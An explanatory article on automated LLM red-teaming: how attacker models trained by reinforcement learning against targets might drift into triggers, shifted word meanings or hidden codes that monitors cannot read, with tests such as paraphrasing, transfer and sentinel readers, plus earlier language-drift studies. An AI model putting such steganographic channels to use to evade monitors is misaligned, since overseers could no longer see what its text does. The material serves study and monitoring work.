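# Whether attacker models trained against target models drift into unreadable channels

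## How one language model is trained to attack another

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody hostile does. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, this mostly means writing prompts that make a model do what its developers tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page or email, which an agent reads and obeys while working for someone other than the attacker. People first wrote these attacks by hand and still do, but since 2022 developers have also trained language models to write them.

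The attacker is the model that writes the prompts, and the target is the model it attacks. Many papers call the target the defender or the victim. A judge scores the target's reply to provide the attacker's reward. The judge can be a trained classifier, another language model with a list of criteria, or a few lines of code that check whether the reply contains a social security number. Some systems, such as the one in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), also have a component that generates goals for the attacker. A monitor is a person or a model that reads the attacker's text to see what the attacker is doing. Training requires an attacker, a target and a judge, but not a monitor.

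### Why developers train attackers

Developers use one language model to attack another for two purposes. The first is to find failures before release. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a model for this because the cost of human testers limits the number and variety of tests they can write. The second is to make training data for defences, since rewarding a model for resisting attacks requires a great many attacks. OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company uses its attacker of that name for both purposes, looking for vulnerabilities before wider deployment and generating attacks while its production models train.

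The paper on the same system, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains that hand-made attack collections are small, so a model soon overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to an adversary who changes tactics. OpenAI therefore used about as much computation to train the attacker as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. It then split one pool of attacks in half, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker attacks and evaluating it on the stronger ones.

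### One step of training

A single step, in its simplest form, goes like this.

1. The attacker receives a goal or a general instruction and samples a prompt *x*, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.
2. The target reads *x* and produces a reply *y*.
3. The judge gives the reply a score R(*y*), which is high if the reply is the failure that the developers are looking for.
4. An update to the attacker's weights makes high-scoring prompts more likely in future.

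Over many steps the attacker climbs towards the maximum of

J(θ) = E[R(*y*)], with *x* drawn from π_θ and *y* drawn from the target's replies to *x*.

Here θ stands for the attacker's weights, π_θ(*x*) for the probability that the attacker writes the prompt *x*, and E for the average over many prompts and replies. The update in step 4 follows the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which the weights should move:

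∇J(θ) = E[R(*y*) · ∇log π_θ(*x*)].

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the prompt *x* more probable, and the first sets how strongly to make that change. The formula contains no derivative of the target or of the judge, so the attacker can learn from a score alone.

Current methods usually score prompts relative to one another instead of using the raw score. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) let the attacker try the same goal several times, subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four prompts score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the first prompt gets a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The update makes the first prompt more likely and the others less likely. If all four had scored the same,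 the attacker would have learned nothing from them. Every token in a prompt gets the same weight, so a stray fragment in a high-scoring prompt is reinforced as much as the words that made the prompt succeed, at least until other samples show that the fragment makes no difference.

The reward R scores only the target's reply and does not take the prompt *x* as an input. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write their basic objective the same way in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Two prompts that draw the same reply therefore get the same reward, even if one is a polite question and the other is a string of word fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a score on the reply gives the attacker no direct feedback on its own text, so they add a second judge that reads the prompt.

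Some judges are given the prompt, but only as context. The classifier of Perez and colleagues takes both *x* and *y*, because whether a reply is offensive can depend on the question. However, in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) found that their method sometimes wrote prompts that triggered the classifier even though the reply was harmless. One of their remedies was to hide the prompt from the judge, so that the reward depended only on the reply.

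Large systems add steps to the same basic loop. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target, read the results and revise before it submits a final attack, which is the only one that counts. Wallace and colleagues give no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, for instance by altering a file that a real intruder could not reach. In their jailbreak tasks, they also reject attacks that do not resemble a plausible user conversation. These checks do assess the prompt, but developers have to add them deliberately.

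### What the attacker can see, and whether the target changes

The procedure described so far is black-box reinforcement learning. The attacker sends text, gets text and a score back, and needs no access to the target's weights. Perez and colleagues wanted a black-box method so that it would work with many targets and many judges. A black-box attacker may still see information that outsiders cannot. The one in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reads the target's full reasoning, but it does so as text, and training still updates the attacker's weights through a reward.

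Wichers and colleagues instead passed gradients through the target. They held the weights of the target and judge fixed and computed how small changes at each position in the prompt would change the judge's score. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so the method searches over probability-weighted blends of tokens, then picks the most likely token at each position. It needs the weights of both the target and the judge, so it can't be used on a target that the attacker can reach only through a company's interface.

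The two methods also start differently. The basic gradient method starts with every token in the vocabulary equally likely at every position, so nothing biases the search towards sentences. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it samples sentences from the first step. Training can reinforce nonsense strings only if the attacker samples them.

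The target can either stay frozen while the attacker trains or be co-trained, so that both models learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues update the two models in turn, ten steps each in their full recipe, and reward the target for the opposite of what they reward in the attacker. They also reward the target for helpful answers to harmless requests, since it could otherwise succeed by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and target.

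The usual argument for co-training is that an attacker trained on a fixed target learns that target's quirks. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers alone, the attackers did better mainly against the model they had practised on, did worse against others, and more often settled on a few strategies, known as mode collapse. Co-training against only one target often ended in mode collapse too, and the remedy that worked was a varied population of targets. Whether the target is frozen or co-trained also matters for readability, because a frozen target can respond only to signals it is already sensitive to, while a co-trained target may change how it responds to a signal during training.

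### Two ways to measure how far a text has moved

Most measurements of drift use one of two quantities. Both compare the attacker with a reference model, a fixed language model that is usually the attacker as it was before it was trained to attack.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*x*) · log[π(*x*) / π_ref(*x*)],

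where the sum runs over everything the model could write. Take a single next word. The reference model gives "you" a probability of 0.5, "we" 0.499 and some odd fragment 0.001. After training, the attacker gives "you" 0.9 and "we" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.499), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Now suppose that training had moved the 0.9 to the odd fragment and left 0.05 for each of the two words. The divergence would be about 5.9, sixteen times as much. Strong preferences among ordinary words are cheap on this measure, and a taste for words that the reference model hardly ever uses is dear. Many developers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, a cost known as the KL penalty.

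Perplexity applies to a particular text and measures how much it surprises a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*_i),

where *p*_i is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. Replace the last with a token to which the model gave one chance in ten thousand, and the perplexity rises to 20.

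Wichers and colleagues measured the logarithm of the perplexity of real attack prompts. It averaged 4.56 for prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot, 4.77 for prompts from a reinforcement-learned attacker, and 11.18 for prompts from their basic gradient method. If those are natural logarithms, the perplexities are roughly 96, 118 and 72,000. Two authors also rated 50 prompts from each automatic method for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The reinforcement-learned prompts averaged 5.00 and the gradient-found ones 1.73. These prompts were only about six tokens long. The reinforcement-learned attacker reproduced the method of Perez and colleagues, which includes a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the good English came from the penalty.

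Neither KL divergence nor perplexity measures readability. An attacker that always writes the same ten-token question, with a perplexity of 20 under the reference model, has a KL divergence of 10 · log 20, or about 30 nats, from that model, even though anybody can read the question. Low perplexity shows that text is predictable under the reference model, but not that it affects the target through its ordinary meaning.

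### Why a red team wants prompts it can read

Perez and colleagues required readable test cases from the outset. They wrote that test cases "should be well-formed natural language" so as to represent failures that users may run into, unlike the nonsensical character strings that gradient-based search can find. A chatbot that misbehaves after a meaningless string has a fault, but its users are unlikely to type that string. Beutel and colleagues likewise say that gradient-found attacks are useful for learning the limits of a model's robustness but are unlike anything a real user would send, even a hostile one. They also penalise long attacks, because real people are more likely to find short and simple ones.

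This reason is weaker when the adversary is a program or a determined intruder. Somebody who plants an instruction in a web page can paste in any string that works without understanding it. Unreadable prompts can also be useful as training data. Wichers and colleagues trained a target to resist 224 prompts from two of their gradient methods, whose prompts had scored lowest for coherence, and then attacked it again. The share of distinct prompts that drew an unsafe reply fell from 57% to 10% for one method and from 12% to 2% for the other. This shows a defence against these two methods, but not which other attacks might still work.

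To make some repairs, people first have to understand why an attack succeeded. Perez and colleagues grouped the questions that had drawn offensive replies, looked for common patterns, and identified specific repairs, such as examples to remove from the training data and phrases to block. OpenAI reports that it also learned from attacks on its Atlas browser agent where to improve monitoring and the safety instructions given to the model.

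The attacker's reward goes up when the target fails, but it goes up just as much when the judge makes a mistake, a risk that Beutel and colleagues call an open problem for the field. In one variant of the gradient method, all the prompts and nearly all the replies came out in German. Wichers and colleagues suspected that their judge, which had seen mostly English, was wrongly marking German text as unsafe. When they translated the replies, the success rate dropped from 24% to 19%. The language of the prompts was a visible clue to this problem, but an unintelligible string gives a monitor no such clue. The monitor then cannot easily tell a weakness in the target from a weakness in the judge, or identify which harm the attacker was after. Readability also depends on the monitor. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, rates the readability of an instruction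 relative to the language skills and technical background of a stated reviewer.

To get well-formed prompts, Perez and colleagues built the attacker from a large pretrained model, which writes ordinary sentences before any training against a target. Training then shapes the text to increase the reward, and the basic reward has no term for readability. An attacker rewarded only for the target's reaction might keep writing prompts that people and monitoring models can read, or it might drift into signals that affect the target but that they misinterpret or cannot understand.

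## What counts as an unreadable channel

An unreadable channel is a repeatable way of influencing the target through text, where a monitor cannot tell by reading the text what in it causes the effect. A string that succeeded once by luck does not qualify, and neither does gibberish that the target ignores. A prompt in perfect English can qualify if its ordinary meaning has nothing to do with its effect.

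### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a cooking chatbot has instructions never to recommend soup, and the judge gives the attacker a point whenever the chatbot recommends it. Training could leave the attacker's prompts in any of five conditions.

The attacker may undergo mode collapse and write one good prompt over and over, such as "It's freezing and I have a bag of carrots. What should I cook?" This is a nuisance for developers who want varied attacks, but the prompt is still readable because anyone can see why it would lead the target to suggest soup.

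The text may instead lose its grammar and fluency and achieve nothing. For example, "Carrots carrots the cold of make make" gets a reply asking the user to rephrase. This is structural drift, but there is no channel because the text doesn't influence the target.

A trigger is a string that means nothing to people but still works on the target. For example, the attacker sends "vintle ]] ladlewise oro" and the chatbot answers with a recipe for leek soup. The target was already sensitive to the string, and the attacker found it by trial and error.

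Ordinary words may also shift in meaning, which is called semantic drift. If developers co-train the two models, "umbrella" might come to mean soup, so that "Can you suggest an umbrella for tonight?" gets a soup recipe. A monitor would find the question odd and could work out the new meaning by comparing a few such prompts with their replies.

Text that carries a hidden code looks ordinary. For example, an attacker might write either "It's raining and there are four of us. What should I cook?" or "There are four of us and it's raining. What should I cook?", and the co-trained target recommends soup only when the rain is mentioned first. To a monitor, both questions look harmless and mean the same thing.

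These cases differ in whether a monitor can work out what the text does and whether the attacker and target formed a convention during training.

| Outcome | Does the text move the target? | Can a monitor recover what it does? | Did the two models form a convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable but repetitive prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broken text that does not work | No | There is nothing to recover | No |
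| Trigger | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary words with shifted meanings | Yes | Seldom from one prompt, often from many prompts and replies | Yes |
| Hidden code in fluent text | Yes | No, the monitor reads something else | Yes |

Triggers, shifted words and hidden codes can all serve as unreadable channels, but they need different fixes. A trigger is a fault in the target that would exist even if nobody had trained an attacker. Shifted words and hidden codes are conventions that develop when the two models are trained together, so it makes sense to look for a fix in that training.

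Other classifications make some of the same distinctions. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studies a cooperative game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener must pick it out. Besides structural and semantic drift, it describes pragmatic drift, in which a person would interpret a message differently from the listener trained with the speaker. In one test case, the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess which one was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly, so the message was a hidden code as defined here. In another case, a speaker used "tree" to mean the ground, which is a shifted word.

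*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* is a taxonomy of ways a model's written reasoning might stop being transparent. It separates steganography, where text looks easy to monitor but carries extra meaning, from linguistic drift, where the language itself is unfamiliar. This distinction is based mainly on how the text looks. A trigger and a privately invented vocabulary would be hard to tell apart by looks alone, although only the vocabulary depends on two models having learned it.

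### What a convention is

Most philosophical work on convention starts from David Lewis's 1969 analysis of conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems. Driving on the right is the stock example. Either side would work, but nobody has a reason to switch while everyone else stays on the right.

Lewis applied the idea to meaning through the signalling game. His illustration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) tells it, is the sexton who hung lanterns in a belfry to let Paul Revere know how the British were coming. The Philosophers' Magazine uses a version with only two states, land and sea. The sexton sees which it is and hangs one lantern or two. The colonists see the lanterns but not the troops, and they guard either the road or the shore. Both sides get a payoff of 1 if the guards are in the right place and 0 if they aren't. If the sexton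 always uses different signals for different states, and the colonists always respond differently to different signals, each side has two possible plans:

| | Colonists: one lantern → road, two → shore | Colonists: one lantern → shore, two → road |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton: land → one lantern, sea → two** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sexton: land → two lanterns, sea → one** | 0 | 1 |

Lewis called the two winning combinations signalling systems. One lantern means "land" in one of them and "sea" in the other, and they work equally well. *Convention for One* (2026) notes that the players must share the assignment, but which signal goes with which state doesn't matter. Messages still work if both sides swap the signals, but every message fails if only one side does.

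The players don't need to discuss any of this beforehand or understand it. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a simple way they can learn it. The sexton has an urn for each state, containing balls marked with signals, and the colonists have an urn for each signal, containing balls marked with acts. Each urn starts with one ball of each kind. On every round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and sends the signal or performs the act marked on it. If they succeed, each puts the ball back and adds another like it.

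Suppose that on the first night the troops come by land, the sexton draws "one lantern" and the colonists draw "road". On the next land night, the sexton will hang one lantern with probability 2/3, and the colonists will respond to one lantern by guarding the road with probability 2/3. This raises their chance of success on a land night from 1/2 to 11/18. On sea nights, one lantern now succeeds only a third of the time, while two lanterns still succeed half the time. Later rewards therefore tend to push "sea" towards two lanterns, so the chance draws on the first night have begun to fix the meaning of both signals.

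Skyrms reports a proof that when the two states are equally likely, this process reaches a signalling system with probability one. Larger games can fail to reach one. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran games of a million rounds each and counted a run as a failure if fewer than 80% of its signals had succeeded. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states and three signals, and 59.4% with eight of each. The failed three-state runs settled at a success rate of about two thirds, with two signals for one state and a single signal shared by the other two. These partial codes still did better than chance, so a search for a one-to-one match between signals and states could miss a convention that is useful to the models.

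Like the urns, policy-gradient training makes rewarded choices more likely, though the proof does not extend to language models. The comparison shows that a convention can exist without anyone planning it or even knowing about it. Lewis's stricter definition required common knowledge among the participants that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Several philosophers reject the common-knowledge condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Ruth Millikan holds that a pattern can be a convention simply because people reproduce it by following precedent. Here, a convention means a pairing of signals with meanings that both models rely on and that could just as well have been different.

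English itself is a convention in this sense, so the sorting question concerns only conventions formed during training. An attacker that writes "please recommend a soup" relies on a convention that the target had already learned from human text. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, for instance by tipping over a medicine bottle as a sign to their later self that they have taken the pill. A single model that plays both attacker and target, as in the self-play system of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, could likewise develop a private usage between its turns in the two roles.

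In terms of Lewis's signaling game, the state is the attacker's goal, the signal is the prompt, and the act is the target's reply. If the attacker only ever has one goal, the other state is an ordinary conversation with no attack. When the target is frozen, only the attacker learns, and the target's existing behavior determines which prompts work. The attacker can therefore find triggers and exploit existing meanings, but the two cannot form a new convention. Co-training removes that obstacle, though an attacker and its target usually lack the common interest that Lewis's players have.

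### Tests and their blind spots

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure how much a particular reader can get out of a text. They compare the receiver of a message with a sentinel, an outsider of similar ability who has not learned the code. For each reader they take the best performance on some task with the message and subtract the best performance without it. This difference, *I*, is the information that the reader can use. The steganographic gap is

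Δ = *I*_receiver − *I*_sentinel.

A positive gap means the message is more useful to the receiver than to the outsider. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of coin flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Seeing the reasoning raised that model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. A model that had not learned the codewords missed 70% of the benefit. In another experiment, a model conveyed loan applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, without ever mentioning it. There was no positive gap because any capable model could pick up the tone.

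Whether a channel is unreadable depends on the task as well as the reader. Anwar and colleagues applied a cipher that changed letters but not numbers. An outsider could still get the answers to arithmetic problems from the text, but could no longer tell whether it contained remarks about being under evaluation. For attack prompts, a sensible task is to predict the target's response. A monitor has recovered what a prompt does if reading the prompt makes the monitor's prediction much more accurate.

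People can also attempt this prediction. If readers can say in advance which prompts will get soup, they can see the content that makes those prompts work. If they cannot, the prompts may be unreadable or the readers may lack some expertise. Coherence ratings, such as those Wichers and colleagues gave their prompts, measure only how a text looks. They cannot rule out a hidden code, because a prompt that contains one can still make sense to a reader.

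Perplexity is easier to measure, since a program can compute it for millions of prompts. But high perplexity can indicate a trigger, broken text that does nothing, or a rare dialect, and a hidden code can have low perplexity. Lazaridou and colleagues also used the probability of a message given the picture it describes, which can expose a fluent sentence with the wrong words. "Mike has a hat" would do well on both scores because it is fluent and true. Most other measures of drift have a similar limit. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) lists several, including overlap with human reference texts, that compare a message with ordinary language but don't measure its effect. It also describes instantaneous coordination, which measures the statistical dependence between a speaker's message and the listener's next action. This can show that a message affects the listener,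 but can't identify which features of the message are responsible.

A more direct test is whether an unrelated model can follow the text. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, applied this test to written reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten evenly spaced points and had three outside models guess the original model's final answer from each fragment. They left out the question so that the outside models could not solve the problem themselves, and they scored agreement with the original model's answer whether or not it was correct. They used three outside models because it was unlikely that all three had drifted in the same direction. They then repeated the test with sibling models, trained in the same way from the same starting point but with different random seeds. If siblings guess each other's answers better than outside models do,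 the training tends to push language in one direction; otherwise, the runs have drifted in different directions.

If an outside model can recover the content, reading it doesn't require a private convention. People may still be unable to read it, since models can use some compressed text that looks like nonsense to people. If the outside model fails, it may just be too weak or have had too little room to reason. Anwar and colleagues found that a sentinel given more room to reason recovered the Sun and Moon codewords more often. Results also depend on how closely the reader is related to the writer. When the writer was a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained to use a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 got more from the text than sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because the models shared tendencies. A reader from the attacker's own family is therefore a poor substitute for an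 independent monitor.

In a transfer test, developers send the attacker's prompts to targets it did not train against and measure their effect without reading them. If the prompts work there, their effect does not depend on a convention private to the attacker and its original target. They may still be unreadable, because different models can be sensitive to the same trigger. If the prompts fail, the attacker may have formed a convention with its original target, but it may also have fitted its attacks to that target's quirks, or the new target may be harder to attack.

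Paraphrasing a prompt can help show whether its effect comes from its meaning or its wording. An independent model rewrites the prompt, and developers check whether the new version still works. If it does, the effect probably comes from the ordinary meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. The carrots prompt would still work, but the two rain prompts would not if the rewriting changed the order of the facts. However, some codes survive paraphrase, as Anwar and colleagues point out, for instance when they depend on content that the paraphraser keeps. A readable prompt can also stop working because the paraphraser dropped a necessary detail or flattened a persuasive tone, and the lost effect then looks like evidence of a code. The test can't be used on a string of word fragments, which has no meaning to preserve.

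For co-trained models, developers can also test for a convention by sending the attacker's final prompts to a copy of the target saved before co-training. If a prompt works on the old copy, the target's original sensitivities are enough to explain it. If it works only on the new copy, training has changed how the target responds. The cause could be a convention, or the target may have become easier to fool in general. Sending plain requests to both copies helps distinguish these explanations, because a general weakening should also let more plain requests through, while a convention should mainly help the attacker's own phrasing. This comparison cannot show whether a prompt is readable, since an unreadable trigger may work on both copies. The results are also hard to interpret if training strengthened an existing sensitivity.

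Lazaridou and colleagues similarly compared two listeners, one that learned alongside the speaker and one that learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. The fixed listener's success with a speaker was a good predictor of how well people would do with the same speaker.

### Two hard cases

An attacker's request for soup in Finnish is unreadable to a monitor who reads only English, but a translator is enough to make it readable. Anwar and colleagues use a similar example, in which a French message has no usable information for readers who know only English, however much information it contains. The Finnish prompt fails the human-reading test with this monitor, and its perplexity may be high under a model trained mostly on English and low under a multilingual one. The remaining tests suggest that the prompt is readable: an unrelated multilingual model can interpret it, an English translation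 still gets the same response, other chatbots respond to it, and it works on the version of the target from before co-training. It makes more sense to judge readability by a monitor who has a translator and a capable outside model, and the Finnish prompt is readable by that standard. It is also doubtful that this counts as drift. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people mix languages too, so a model that does so may not have moved away from human language.

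The verdict changes if the English translation fails against the target. Anyone can still find out what the Finnish prompt means, but its meaning doesn't explain why it works. The target may have learned its rule about soup mainly from English examples, and a monitor who knows this can predict the effect. Without such an explanation, the Finnish prompt is an example of the other hard case, a readable prompt that works for reasons no reader can see.

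Suppose the prompt "Please suggest a dinner for Thursday" gets a recommendation of soup nearly every time, and the same sentence with "Wednesday" never does. Human readers understand every word, perplexity is low, and an outside model can restate the request accurately, so the prompt would pass a test of comprehension. But it would fail a test of prediction, because neither the people nor the outside model could have said that "Thursday" leads to soup. If "Thursday" also works on the old copy of the target, saved before co-training, it is a trigger that happens to be an ordinary word. If it works only on the co-trained target, and plain requests for soup have not become more successful, a hidden code is more likely. Developers would also need to read the replies, in case the chatbot is recommending stew and the judge is mistaking it for soup.

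Even strong evidence of a hidden code may not reveal what the code means. Lazaridou and colleagues showed that "Mike has a hat" conveyed something to the trained listener that it did not convey to people, but they could only guess what. They suggested that it might mean the hat was yellow, or that the correct picture had darker pixels.

A prompt is readable if a monitor can tell from the text what it does, even without a full account of the target's inner workings. Few people could explain exactly why one polite wording persuades a chatbot slightly more often than another, but that doesn't make every such prompt unreadable. The carrots prompt is readable if reading it lets a monitor predict soup, even though its exact success rate is unknown. The Thursday prompt consists of six ordinary words, but it is an unreadable channel if reading it doesn't help a monitor predict the target's replies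 and the attacker can use it repeatedly.

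## Language drift between cooperating models

The worry that models will drift into a private language when they learn from each other's reactions goes back to experiments published between 2017 and 2021. These experiments involved no attacks. Small networks played games in which both usually did better if they understood each other, and the researchers mostly wanted them to keep using English so that they could later work with people. Brandizzi traces the older idea of drift to the linguist Edward Sapir, who described human languages as shifting cumulatively in particular directions. In machine learning, "drift" has come to mean that a model that learned ordinary language from human text gets worse at it once training rewards something else.

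### Negotiators and invented codes

Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues (2017) encountered language drift in *Deal or No Deal?* while training two networks to bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls), but each has private values for them. They exchange messages and then separately record who gets what, and both score zero if the records differ. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with each other to raise their scores.

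When both networks learned from practice, their messages diverged from human language. In Lewis's slides for a talk on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, one network writes "balls have zero to me to me to me" and its partner writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The paper and slides report no test of whether the repetition told the partner anything, so the example shows that the networks lost grammar but not that they developed a code.

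Lewis and colleagues responded by freezing the partner and by following every four reward updates with one update on human dialogues. This kept the language close to English. The perplexity of human messages was 5.86 under the trained network, compared with 5.47 under the network that had only imitated people. But training with a frozen partner led the network to adapt to that partner's quirks. It beat the partner by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, yet lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. Networks designed to get high scores tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people.

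In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues started with networks that knew no human language. An answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, which vary in colour, shape and style, with four options for each. A questioner has to find out two of the object's three attributes. Each sends one meaningless symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Both get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong.

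In every version of the game, the networks learned to succeed on all the objects they had practised with. What they invented depended on how much room they had:

- With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, as in a codebook. On objects held back from training, for which the codebook had no entry, the pair succeeded only 25.6% of the time.
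- With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, there was exactly one symbol for each attribute and each value. The networks still didn't use them that way. The meaning of an answer depended on the task and on the round in which it came, and success on new objects was 38.5%.
- With only four answer symbols, and with the answerer's memory erased between rounds, each answer finally kept one meaning for a given question. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%, and an outsider could write a dictionary.

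All of these codes earned the same reward, much as either signalling system works for the sexton and the colonists. Restrictions on the channel determined which code the networks developed. However, these networks didn't start with English, so the experiment can't show whether a model that does will stop using it.

### From French to German by way of English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a game to measure language drift. A sender reads a French caption and writes an English message. A receiver reads only the message and translates it into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks, so their shared language began as English. They then trained together on the French and German captions of 30,000 photographs. Lee and colleagues kept the English captions of the same photographs aside to check how the messages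 had changed.

The sender's reward was

R = log *p*_B(German | message),

where *p*_B is the probability that the receiver gives to the correct German caption. The sender learned by policy gradient, as attackers do, while ordinary supervised training taught the receiver to produce the correct German from whatever the sender wrote. The reward has no term for the quality of the English. Left to itself, the sender repeated the same token over and over, so Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French sentence.

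They measured both translations with BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that counts the word sequences an output shares with a human translation:

BLEU = 100 · B · (*p*_1 · *p*_2 · *p*_3 · *p*_4)^(1/4).

Here *p*_n is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the human version, and B lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Suppose the human caption is "a child sitting on a rock formation" and the output is "a child sitting on a big rock". Six of the seven single words match, as do four of the six pairs, three of the five triples and two of the four quadruples. The lengths are equal, so B is 1 and the score is about 64. "The kid perches atop some boulders" would score zero, although it means nearly the same thing. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, but BLEU still measures meaning only indirectly, through wording.

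Before joint training, the French-to-German score was 16.30 and the French-to-English score was 27.18. Reward training made the pair better at the task, raising the German score to 24.51, but it made the messages much worse English, cutting the English score to 12.38.

Most of the German gain came from the receiver adapting to photo captions, which did not require drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the sender and trained only the receiver, the German score rose to 22.37. Training the sender as well raised the German score by about 2 more points but lowered the English score by nearly 15.

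The sender's messages were garbled, so good paraphrasing does not explain the low BLEU score. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", with further repeats. The receiver's German correctly described an elderly man looking at a table, though it put him in a black shirt. The message contains no word for "man", so the receiver had learned to infer him from something else. The sender reproduced only 57% of the articles and similar words in the human English, against 74% in the best-constrained version of the experiment. It presumably lost so many because these words help the receiver less.

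In one run, the word "punk" clearly shifted to mean "child". The sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the receiver translated this perfectly as a child sitting on a rock. The sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose human English contained "child". No training data connected the two words, so the agents must have formed this convention while training together.

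#### Rewarding fluency and meaning

Lee and colleagues then tried adding terms to the sender's reward. A language-model term favours messages that are likely English:

R_LM = log *p*_B(German | message) + β_LM · log *p*_LM(message).

A grounding term favours messages that fit the photograph:

R_G = log *p*_B(German | message) + β_G · log *p*_G(photograph | message).

The probability *p*_LM comes from a language model trained on human English, and *p*_G comes from a separate model that matches captions to pictures. The β coefficients set the weight of each term. Neither translator sees the photograph. A third version of the reward used both terms.

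Lee and colleagues use made-up messages to show why one term is not enough. In their example, the sender wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no added term, the agents could settle on "floopy globber". The language-model term rules that out but allows "democracy is a political system", which is good English and works just as well if the receiver has learned to translate it as two elephants and a lion. With both terms, the sender has to write something like "a pair of elephants and a large feline". The messages their networks actually wrote were less dramatic than these examples.

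| Training | Text behind the language model | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | – | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only | – | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | – | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | – | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language model | Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With language model | Photo captions (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With language model | Photo captions (Flickr30k) | 24.85 | 27.60 |
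| With language model | All three | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| With both terms | Wikipedia | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With both terms | Photo captions (MS COCO) | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| With both terms | Photo captions (Flickr30k) | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| With both terms | All three | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The language-model term recovered most of the lost English. It worked best when its model was trained on photo captions, the kind of text the sender was supposed to write, and adding other kinds of text did not help. Grounding alone hardly raised the English score, as expected, because it rewards meaning and the score measures wording. Grounding added another 1 to 2 points when combined with the language-model term.

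The German scores in the table matter just as much, because every version that held the sender to English also beat the version that let it drift. Unconstrained training had found a private code that worked less well than English, probably because there are so many possible messages to search through.

Senders trained with only the language-model term overused common words and scattered quotation marks, which are frequent in the text that language models learn from and rare in captions. One message left out the colour of the old man's jacket. The language model scored these senders' messages as slightly more fluent than those of senders trained with both terms, but they were further from the human English. A monitor that checked only fluency would therefore have given the higher rating to the senders that had drifted more.

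This translation game became a standard test, and Lu, Singhal and colleagues used it to try a different remedy in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020).

### Testing the messages on people

BLEU needs a human translation to compare with, and it can't detect a fluent, accurate message that tells the receiver something extra. In their picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also put people in the listener's place. They had a separate measure for each type of drift:

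- For structural drift, they used log *p*(*m*), the log probability of the message under a general language model.
- For semantic drift, they used log *p*(*m* | *i*), its log probability under a model that has seen the picture *i*.
- For pragmatic drift, they took the trained listener's success rate minus that of human listeners.

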